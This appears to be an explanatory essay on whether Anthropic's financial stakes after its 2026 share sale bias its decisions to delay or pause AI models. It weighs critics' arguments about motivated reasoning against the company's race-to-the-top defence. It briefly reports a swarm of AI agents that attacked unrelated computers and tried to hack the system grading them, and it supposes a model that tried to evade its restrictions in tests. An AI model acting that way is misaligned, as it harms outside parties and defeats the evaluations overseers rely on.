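# Financial incentives and Anthropic's judgement about when to slow down

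## The company, its money and the decisions in dispute

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes Claude, a family of models that businesses use for programming, accounting and other office work. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, led the group and are now the company's chief executive and president. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Its leaders warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity, but they also build some of the most advanced AI and sell it for billions of dollars a month. They, their staff and their investors grow richer as the company grows. Critics argue that this money biases the leaders' judgement about when to slow down. The company answers that it shows the rest of the industry how to build AI carefully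 and still succeed.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on conversations with several former employees, reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of the former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Some prominent former allies now make much the same accusation against Anthropic that its founders made against OpenAI's leaders.

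Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, and must list in it the risks to investors. Anthropic warns there that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if people develop or deploy it irresponsibly. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) highlights this warning.

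People in the industry call Anthropic a frontier AI company, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. Such a company trains a model by running large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months on text, code and other data. It tests the model, uses it internally and then sells access to it. The main expense is "compute", which means the chips and the data centres around them. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large owners of data centres. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing for the research and development of future models. Future models therefore accounted for about 80% of this spending.

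### The money

For most of its life Anthropic ran on investors' money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that its operations first brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has spent surprisingly little of what it raised. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion still in hand that October. Nearly half of the money came in a single private round in late May. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives the size of that round, and Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* gives the "post-money" valuation, which includes the new cash. Anthropic's other private fundraising since 2021 totals roughly $76 billion.

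Sales have grown exceptionally fast, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, found that quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. The public share sale (an initial public offering, or IPO) was the largest in history, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the same time, Anthropic sold shares directly to chosen investors in a private placement. Within days the shares had dropped below the offer price, as Reuters reported on 24 November in *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, gives that day's closing price. By early December the shares had more than recovered, and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), a French market report, says they reached a record high.

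Anthropic has also committed to large spending on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the latest total, $900.9 billion through 2045, from an amendment to the S-1 dated 10 November.

| Date | Item | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to October 2026 | All money raised before the public share sale | about $141 billion | Mowshowitz |
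| Late May 2026 | Private funding round (Series H) | $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion | Tully; Futurum Group |
| January to June 2025 | Revenue | $1.2 billion | Nolan |
| January to June 2026 | Revenue | $16.3 billion | Nolan |
| July to September 2026 | Revenue | $17 billion | Nolan |
| 10 November 2026 | Commitments to buy and lease, mostly computing | $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due by the end of September 2027 | EconoTimes |
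| November 2026 | Public share sale, at $83 a share | $81.3 billion | NPR |
| November 2026 | Private placement | $26 billion | NPR |
| 19 November 2026 | Market value after the first day, at $97.17 a share | about $1.75 trillion | ABC News |
| 24 November 2026 | Market value at $81.91 a share, on the same share count | about $1.5 trillion | price from Faisal |
| 3 December 2026 | Market value during trading, at $122.14 a share | about $2.2 trillion | ABC Bourse |

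Press reports of the company's market value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, apparently because journalists are using two share counts. The market values in the table imply about 18 billion shares. This "fully diluted" count, also used for the $1.5 trillion in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), includes shares that employees and others have a right to but do not yet hold. Other reports imply about 13.2 billion shares. Using that smaller count, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put the company at $1.57 trillion on 3 December, the same day ABC Bourse put it at $2.2 trillion. Comparing a first-day value based on the larger count with a later value based on the smaller one shows a fall from $1.76 trillion to about $1 trillion, although the share price fell by 16% between the two closes.

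Accounts of its profits differ just as widely. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, calls the company "nowhere near profitable", while Mowshowitz calls it profitable. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but Nolan traced $72.4 billion of that to an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The recorded debt grows whenever the company becomes more valuable. The operating loss, which excludes the notes, was $693 million in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter. Anthropic roughly breaks even on its ordinary business while growing very fast, and investors who value it at over a trillion dollars are paying for that growth.

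### What it costs to wait

The dispute is over slowdown decisions, which are decisions to delay, limit or stop a model's training, internal use or release, or to support rules that would require such steps.

Suppose that Anthropic's engineers finish a new Claude model in March, but testers find behaviour they cannot explain and management holds the model back until May. Customers who wanted it keep using the old one or try a rival's. They can leave easily because about 80% of revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts, as Kahn noted, let them cut back or quit with little or no notice. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, which rents out AI supercomputers, $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It would therefore owe this one supplier $2.5 billion over the two months, whether or not it had a new model to sell. Anthropic also cannot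 simply cancel its computing contracts, because 70% by value of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully examined are non-cancellable.

The lost sales are harder to estimate. Growth of 47% in a quarter is about 14% a month. If the delay stopped growth for two months but drove no existing customers away, Anthropic would forgo about $2.4 billion in revenue. That may be too high, because some of the growth presumably comes from customers finding new uses for models they already have. It may also be far too low, because five customers account for about a quarter of revenue, and losing one of them to a competitor would reduce revenue long after May.

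A pause in training is cheaper at first, because the chips can serve customers instead. In the third quarter Anthropic was renting extra capacity at short notice for much more than it pays under its long contracts, which is the main reason it slipped back into an operating loss. The pause costs money later, when the next model is late. Limits on internal use also have a delayed effect, because AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Mowshowitz thinks "closing the loop" on that process is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and he says the company claims in its S-1 that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Supporting a law is different because, if the law binds every developer, no rival is free to pick up the customers. Anthropic then gives up some growth but keeps its position relative to its rivals.

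A delay of a few months would not ruin Anthropic. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about double what its commitments require over the following year. Dario Amodei has said that the company plans its computing purchases around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat nine times in ten. The financial strain comes later. EconoTimes puts the commitments up to the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, which works out at roughly $117 billion a year from October 2027 onwards. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic tells investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations, and on these numbers that is true. If it stopped growing, it would have to find the money elsewhere or renegotiate contracts on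 an enormous scale.

Anthropic has also had a publicly traded stock since November. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that when the company makes a safety decision that hurts profits, the stock will react and investors will have reason to apply pressure. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. He added that the money strengthened the company's resolve.

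### Bias, lies and honest mistakes

Amodei may sincerely mean that promise, and the critics' argument does not assume otherwise. A few separate ideas tend to get confused in this dispute.

A person has a conflict of interest when they must judge a question and stand to gain from one answer. The conflict exists before they make the judgement, and it does not imply that the judgement is wrong. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has a conflict of interest but may still be right that a patient needs surgery. Anthropic's managers have a conflict of interest whenever they consider a delay, because they own shares in the company and the delay would reduce its sales.

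Motivated reasoning is the habit of weighing evidence, usually without noticing, so that it supports a conclusion one has reason to want. Incentive capture occurs when a whole organisation's judgements come to follow its financial interests instead of its stated purpose. The two often occur together, but an organisation can become captured without anyone in it reasoning badly.

The model that was ready in March might, for example, have tried to get round its restrictions in 3 of 100 test runs. A manager who thinks the model is dangerous but tells the public it is safe is lying. A second manager blames a badly designed test, and would have done so with no money at stake. If she is wrong, she has made an honest mistake. A third is engaging in motivated reasoning, because he orders a repeat of the test after a bad result but would have accepted a good result the first time. Repeating a test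 is ordinary diligence, so nothing he does looks improper, and he would be sincerely offended by the suggestion that revenue influenced him. In a case of incentive capture, everyone could be doing a competent job within the time allowed, but the testers had only two weeks because the sales team had already announced a launch date, and the people who objected to the previous release have since left.

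Lies, honest mistakes and motivated mistakes call for different evidence. A lie may leave a trace, such as an internal message that contradicts a public statement. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, with some models held back needlessly and others released too soon. Motivated mistakes tend to favour the more profitable choice. A single decision can rarely reveal that tendency, so one hurried release is too little evidence for a critic's case, as is one costly delay for a defender's.

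People can want a conclusion that is also true. If a delay by Anthropic alone would only hand the lead to a more careless developer, its managers are right to press on, even if doing so makes them rich. Anthropic also has a financial reason to be cautious. It warns investors in the S-1 that employees who joined for its safety mission may leave if they come to think the company has abandoned it, and losing them would be expensive. Ambition, curiosity and old rivalries might also influence the company's decisions, and would do so even if nobody's wealth depended on them.

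The critics therefore have to show that the financial stakes themselves affect when the company slows down. That means showing that people who knew everything the current decision-makers know about the models, the rivals and the risks, but who owned no shares and answered to no investors, would slow down sooner. Nobody can run that comparison directly.

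## The critics' case that money bends Anthropic's judgement

Without that comparison, the critics argue from the position that Anthropic's managers are in. Few of them set the argument out formally. In its strongest form, including a fourth premise that most of them leave unsaid, it goes like this:

1. Nobody can yet measure how dangerous the next model will be, or whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, so somebody has to judge.
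2. The people at Anthropic who make that judgement gain a great deal if they decide to continue.
3. Gains on that scale bias honest people, usually without their noticing.
4. Nothing pushes the same people equally hard towards stopping.

Critics conclude that when people with a financial stake in Anthropic judge it right to continue, their judgement deserves less trust than the same judgement from equally well-informed people with nothing to gain.

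Two of the critics offer themselves as examples. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) says that for years he played down colleagues' warnings about the technology he had helped to invent, "believing what I needed to believe". Shaya Zarkesh (2026) resigned from Anthropic in the summer of 2026 after almost two years. According to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh had doubts about the company while working there, but "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

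The premise about gains needs little proof, since anyone can look up the share price. Most people on both sides accept that the evidence about danger is ambiguous. If a test could settle whether a model was safe, a manager's wealth would matter much less, because outsiders could check the result. Zarkesh explains why no such test exists. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text, but that is only a rough guide to the harm it could do, because later training and safety filters change its behaviour. Testing the behaviour directly gets harder as models improve and their failures become harder to detect.

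The critics' argument depends mostly on the other two premises. One is that large gains bias honest people, which psychology experiments can help to test. The other is that nothing at Anthropic pushes back equally hard. The risk of losing safety-minded staff is a counterweight, but its strength can be judged only from the company's record.

### How money could reach a decision

Of the financial pressures on Anthropic, the cost of computing has the least to do with personal gain. Safety researchers cannot study the newest models unless somebody builds them, and that requires chips that customers and investors pay for. Even a manager who wants only safe AI therefore has a reason to protect revenue. If Anthropic falls behind, its safety team loses the models it needs and its leaders lose some of their influence on rivals and governments.

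Zarkesh thinks altruism can turn into a competitive motive, because someone who expects Anthropic to do more good than its competitors has a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and can use that case to justify one compromise after another. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might put the company behind. By this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Now it thinks it is desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Every change favoured growth, as you would expect from motivated reasoning. But Anthropic's leaders could also have made the same changes through honest learning, if they found that a company slightly behind the frontier had no influence.

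Some safety advocates argue that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. Cloud companies and investors, they say, will not spend billions on a developer that might shelve the finished model for reasons of conscience, so the developer has to behave like any other business, whatever its founders want. Their main example is OpenAI. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, offered to hire him and his staff. Altman was back in charge within days. But most of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to leave, and without them Microsoft's offer would have been worth much less. Anthropic is also harder to pressure than OpenAI was, because it has several suppliers and a large cash reserve. The argument is stronger for a pause of two or three years than for a delay of some months.

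Existing shareholders put a different kind of pressure on the company, because they bought their shares on the basis of a forecast. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion at about the time Amodei called for a slowdown. Investors who believed that figure don't have to demand that a model come out by a certain date, because managers know they will have to explain the company's results at the end of the quarter and can set the timetable accordingly, months before anyone has tested the model.

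Personal wealth affects even the people whose job is to find problems. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), a proposal that circulated in the AI safety community, points out that nearly everyone AI companies employ to sound the alarm could lose huge sums by doing so. A tester's 50,000 Anthropic shares would have lost about $760,000 in value between the market closes of 19 and 24 November. A test result that alarmed investors could easily cause a similar loss, and the tester would know this when deciding whether to report an odd result. Paying testers in cash would remove their stake, but it would not remove the stake of the executives who decide what to do with the findings, or reduce the computing bill.

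Hiring can tilt a company's judgement without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 100 researchers consider working at Anthropic, and 60 think it is right to build frontier models while 40 think it is wrong. If half of the doubters turn the job down or soon resign, 60 of the remaining 80 agree with the company, so support rises from 60% to 75%. Money strengthens this filter, because a doubter who stays away or leaves early gives up valuable shares.

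Those who stay also hear the same case repeatedly. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report, describes how Amodei leads the staff through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks, jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests". Zarkesh found it particularly hard to recognise biases that so many intelligent and well-meaning colleagues shared. Agreement among Anthropic's employees, who number more than 5,000 according to Nolan, is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. But the filter may select people more for their willingness to carry on than for their optimism. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, told Time that colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and were trying to do their own part of it safely, even when they thought the whole thing might spiral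 out of control. A company could therefore fail to slow down even if many of its employees were worried.

Karpf expects pay to influence outside judges as well. Amodei has proposed that evaluators from independent groups, such as the testing organisation METR, work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills as the people at the next desk, but a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply to join them. Until then, the evaluator has a reason not to offend a future employer. But some people move the other way. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) announced that he was going to METR.

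Even with no money at stake, people who have given years to a project do not want to find out that it did harm. Bengio told himself that if catastrophic risks were real they were remote, and that somebody would find a solution in time. He changed his mind only when ChatGPT came out and he saw how far the field had advanced. His admission supports the claim that honest experts can fool themselves, but he describes his motive as love of the work, so he might have made the same mistake with no prospect of profit.

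Zarkesh adds that people who think of themselves as altruists find it "extraordinarily uncomfortable" to think that their work may be harmful. A low opinion of the competition makes that thought easier to bear. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of the other companies that might lead, so the more its employees trust OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend racing against it. If this is right, Anthropic is likely to be slower than a neutral observer to credit rivals' concessions. Zarkesh's example of such a concession is OpenAI's decision in November to publish data on how quickly its base models are improving, which AI companies normally guard closely. Zarkesh allows that OpenAI may have preferred this measure because it suits OpenAI.

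Bengio and Zarkesh are unusual witnesses because both changed their minds, and people who examine their consciences and find nothing wrong seldom publish letters saying so.

### What different critics conclude

Bengio asks AI company employees who put safety first to leave. He does not condemn those who stay, and he accepts that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks the companies' safety teams are not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He says that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit incentives and the race they believe they are in. He rejects the argument that America must beat China in the race, and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. His essay is also a recruitment appeal, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit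 AI developer with no shareholders.

Benton blames competition, which he argues pushes all frontier companies to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. He does not single out Anthropic, his former employer, although he thinks luck is part of the reason it has had no incident as severe as OpenAI's worst. If competition is the whole explanation, taking away every manager's shares would change little, because the company would still need to keep up.

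Karpf, who often analyses technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he writes and has a conscience, but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals for regulation all benefit Anthropic, because they would make the whole industry adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. This is weak evidence of bias, since a company that sincerely believed in testing would start early and also want a law requiring it. Karpf's main point is about power, and most of it would stand even if Amodei's judgement were excellent. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and he thinks it is a mistake to let an industry design its own oversight, even when its leaders mean well.

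Nate Soares belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants frontier AI development halted. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his online name, So8res (2026), he asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you expect to do it more safely than others. He also asks whether being paid billions changes the answer, but says he is unsure. He is surer that anyone who takes on this responsibility must do everything possible to "change the circumstances", and he accuses Anthropic's leaders of not acting as their own beliefs require. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans. Either money or ordinary caution in a television interview would explain such an answer.

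In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz finds a similar gap in an essay Amodei published in January 2026. He takes its message to be that AI might kill everyone but that nobody should call for anything too costly. He says Amodei rules out doing very much on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. Oliver Habryka, another critic from the AI safety community, holds a broadly similar view. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Their view shows how hostile some former allies have become, but it isn't evidence that money is the reason.

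### What Amodei has conceded

Amodei accepts much of this. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Mowshowitz criticises, is about AI systems that could work on their own for days or weeks, as a skilled employee does. Quartz reports that Amodei calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", and interprets him as saying that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. Quartz agrees about the trap but adds that he is in it himself, "collecting revenue".

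In September he wrote, in a passage that Karpf quotes with approval, that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and make the risks more acute. Karpf also quotes the argument that evaluators placed inside the companies would give a "second opinion free of commercial incentives". Such an opinion is of little use to a company unless commercial incentives affect its own judgement. Anthropic made a similar admission in its early safety rules, which committed it to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It later removed that commitment.

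Most of these statements describe a race, which can push people to take dangerous risks even when they judge those risks correctly. Imagine two managers with the same test results, which a disinterested expert would read as a 2% chance of disaster. The first reads the results correctly but releases the model anyway, because a rival is about to release something worse. The second has persuaded himself that the chance is 0.2%. A law that binds every developer solves the first manager's problem, and he should welcome it. The second will find the same law excessive and, if legislators ask his advice, will suggest a weaker one.

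Amodei has conceded that AI companies are in a race, and he proposes common rules as the remedy. The critics' argument also depends on Anthropic itself misjudging. His remark about a second opinion nearly concedes that this could happen, but he has not said that money distorted any particular Anthropic decision.

### Less trust or none

The critics' premises support the claim that outsiders should give less weight to Anthropic's judgement, but some critics write as if those premises showed that its judgement is worthless.

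Suppose an outsider thinks continuing is equally likely to be right or wrong. A disinterested panel would approve continuing in 90% of cases where it is right and 20% where it is wrong, so the panel's approval should raise the outsider's confidence that continuing is right to about 82%. A biased management might approve in 98% of cases where continuing is right and 60% where it is wrong, so its approval should raise that confidence only to about 62%. If management would approve regardless of the test results, its approval should leave the outsider's confidence at 50%.

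Even if money has made Anthropic's opinion in favour of continuing worthless, that is not evidence that continuing is wrong. Critics who want to show that Anthropic should stop need separate arguments about the danger.

To establish the strong claim, the critics would have to show that Anthropic's leaders would carry on regardless of the evidence. Some of the company's recent behaviour makes that hard to believe. Zarkesh finds the company's net effect on the world hard to justify, but gives it credit for delaying the training of its next frontier model and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The weak claim is much easier to defend, but the right discount depends on how often a biased management approves what a disinterested one would reject. The example used 60% against 20%, but nobody knows the real figures.

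Anthropic's financial interest is a reason to discount only the claims that outsiders have to take on trust. Anyone can examine the argument that a more careless rival would take the lead if Anthropic paused, and that argument is no weaker because Anthropic profits from it. But when Anthropic interprets the results of an unpublished test, outsiders have little besides the company's word.

A decision to stop is more persuasive when it comes from managers who are biased towards continuing. With the same invented numbers, an outsider should be about 95% confident that stopping is right if the biased management chooses it, compared with 89% if the disinterested panel does. A reader made a related point in a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's announcement that he was joining the company. The reader suggested that people who call for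 putting safety first may be more believable if they stand to lose money by it, but still thought it better for anyone who speaks to the public to have no visible stake, because listeners struggle to tell what is in the company's interest.

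## Anthropic's case that commercial success serves caution

Anthropic's defenders argue that if the company closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would carry on, and its customers would go to them. They say a careful company near the front of the field can do safety research on the strongest models, set practices that rivals copy, and get a hearing from governments. All this takes revenue and a great deal of capital, so on this view the company's wealth is a by-product of pursuing its mission.

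Dario Amodei sets out the reasoning in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He recalls that people used to ask whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as though the chance of disaster were fixed. He decided that the risk depends heavily on how developers build the technology, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The rest of the defence relies on this premise, because a careful developer would have little to offer if advanced AI were equally dangerous in anyone's hands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the premise without really arguing for it.

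### How the race to the top works

Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". Suppose Anthropic starts publishing a long report on the dangers of each model before releasing it. Some engineers like this and take jobs there instead of at a rival. The rival learns why it lost them and starts publishing its own reports. After a while, any developer without one looks negligent, and even companies that never cared about the dangers publish them too.

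Amodei says he encourages this process. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of one of its responsible practices, he says, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He thinks people underestimate these pressures because nobody directs them, and he compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He denies that "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

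Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, puts more weight on cost. In *#226*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he argues that rivals are more likely to adopt a safety measure if it is cheap, so Anthropic should do the hard early work of making it function and lowering its cost. He compares this with solar power, which needed subsidised research before it could compete with coal. His example from Anthropic is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Karnofsky used to fund campaigns for farm animals, and remembers that ten protesters could get a company to promise cage-free eggs because the promise cost it little.

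Rivals do seem to have adopted some inexpensive measures. Nearly all the big developers now have safety frameworks, which state the safeguards a model needs at a given level of ability. But Karnofsky developed that idea with people at METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, so inventing it did not require a frontier company. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Anthropic signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices later that month. Amodei says the accord advocates similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, but an alarming incident at OpenAI and an invitation from the president may have helped too.

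CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. This is better evidence because a critic has no obvious reason to concede either point. Mowshowitz is a little warier of the hiring argument. Applicants who want to seem a good fit at Anthropic will praise whatever the company is known for, and rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

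A developer can copy a cheap filter and lose almost nothing, but copying a three-month delay means giving up growth and perhaps customers. The race to the top is therefore likely to have the least influence on the decisions that critics worry about. Karnofsky's own examples support this. He says some people think one popular training method, in which people rate a model's answers, spread because it made models more useful. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith is wary of any story about the company's good influence that requires it to accept crippling commercial costs.

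Amodei writes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and most of his plan for pacing relies on governments. He does not claim that setting an example will be enough to slow the industry.

### First place or second

Amodei also admits that the strategy has a drawback. He says the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". When Anthropic releases a better model, its rivals hurry to match it. Mowshowitz summarizes this by saying that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and draws others into both races.

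*“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by saying that the strategy works only for a company at the frontier. Anthropic had gone further in a comment after the White House accord, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as "you can’t do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that better, and his November essay says the race to the top still works from behind, but less powerfully.

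Anthropic could be good for the world and still be wrong to lead the field, so a defence of its existence does not by itself justify every attempt to get ahead. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose, with invented ones, that a careful company in first place lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points through its influence on others and adds 1 point by speeding up the field. In second place, following closely, it lowers the risk by 1.5 points and adds 0.2. Compared with a world without the company, the risk is then 1 point lower if it leads and 1.3 points lower if it follows.

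Anthropic's spending on growth can't show whether the company treats money as a means or an end. Calvin's complaints included its in-house chip team, its $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied that much of what Calvin criticised follows from the company's strategy. That is true, but a company that cared only about its share price would have bought the same chips. Only decisions in which caution costs money can distinguish the two motives. Amodei cited nine, including keeping the Mythos models from general release for months.

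### Why Amodei came round to slowing down

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says the idea made little sense then, because the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He says studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

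By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He feared that, unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

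He now regards current models as a "gold mine" for safety research and believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have, not that companies halt training.

Amodei's argument about 2023 is better than it may sound. A pause then would also have delayed the models worth studying, so researchers might have reached today's position later and hardly better prepared. But Amodei himself says that society needs more time to debate how people should use AI, and that pacing would provide it. Legislators would also have benefited from an extra year in 2023.

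His change of mind seems to count modestly against motivated reasoning, because he named the evidence that moved him, and it moved him towards slower growth. However, he also promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Someone can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still find reasons never to let their own company fall behind.

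### Money as a cushion

When Amodei promised at the share listing not to bend to business pressure, he added, according to NPR, that the sale had put the company in a stronger financial position to keep its resolve. He has a point about the finances, since a developer short of cash may have to release a model to pay for its chips. With the $107.3 billion from the public sale and private placement added to its September reserves, Anthropic has about three and a half times what its commitments require by September 2027, and two months without growth would barely reduce that margin.

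Even with ample cash, Anthropic could lose its position at the frontier by pausing for long. CA23 claims that the company's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and "burn its lead" on safety research. The post estimates that the lead will be less than a month. If so, a company that stops for six months ends up more than five months behind. Anthropic could use its money to extend the lead only by spending it on faster development, which would reduce its reserves and speed up its competitors. Anthropic's defenders say that its influence depends on being at the frontier, which gives them an argument against long delays even if the company has enough money to pause.

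Karnofsky says that many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted it to spend effort on safety, and that their skill gives it some slack to do so. A few years ago he was not sure that a company could both compete and put safety first. He thought Anthropic might have to choose between becoming irrelevant and acting like all the others, but things have gone better than he expected. Still, when the interviewer suggested that fiercer competition might soon absorb nearly all the company's resources, he called that "a very strong possibility".

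### Defenders on their own bias

Karnofsky is far from a neutral defender of Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined the company in January 2025 and was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's own rules on which safeguards and risk assessments its models require. His interviewer guessed that his family's stake in the company was worth tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Since the listing, each co-founder's shares have been worth more than $20 billion, at least twenty times the upper end of that guess.

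He calls the concern about money "totally legitimate" and says listeners should consider the incentives of anyone speaking from inside an AI company. He says he has never cared much about money and that Anthropic's success would not change how he lives, but he doesn't expect people to believe this. He says they should examine his arguments and the company's record, or simply not trust any AI company. He adds that nearly everyone's views are distorted by ideology or personal history, and that financial interest, though important, is not completely different from these influences.

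That advice helps with arguments, but not with decisions that rest on confidential test results. Indifference to luxury does not remove the conflict either, because altruism can also become a reason to keep Anthropic ahead, as Zarkesh argues.

Carlsmith took a more practical precaution when he joined in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He said he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave, or see Anthropic's shares lose value, but recognised that some risk of distortion remained. He had also published many of his views on AI beforehand, so readers can check whether they change.

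In his essay, he gives a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and says that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He still thinks the company is probably good for the world on balance, because it is unusually likely to take helpful actions that only frontier developers can take. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but warns that this comparison must account for what its staff would otherwise be doing. An employee seeking reassurance would be unlikely to write most of this, so his favourable judgement is easier to believe.

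Carlsmith also disagrees with Amodei about why anyone should build the technology. Amodei cites AI's benefits, the danger of authoritarian states building it first and his belief that developers can make AI safe. Carlsmith thinks the benefits do not currently justify the risk, and that the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else otherwise would. If governments could enforce a worldwide halt, that excuse would disappear. He also notes that people can easily abuse the excuse by saying that others will build AI anyway when they mostly want to be involved themselves.

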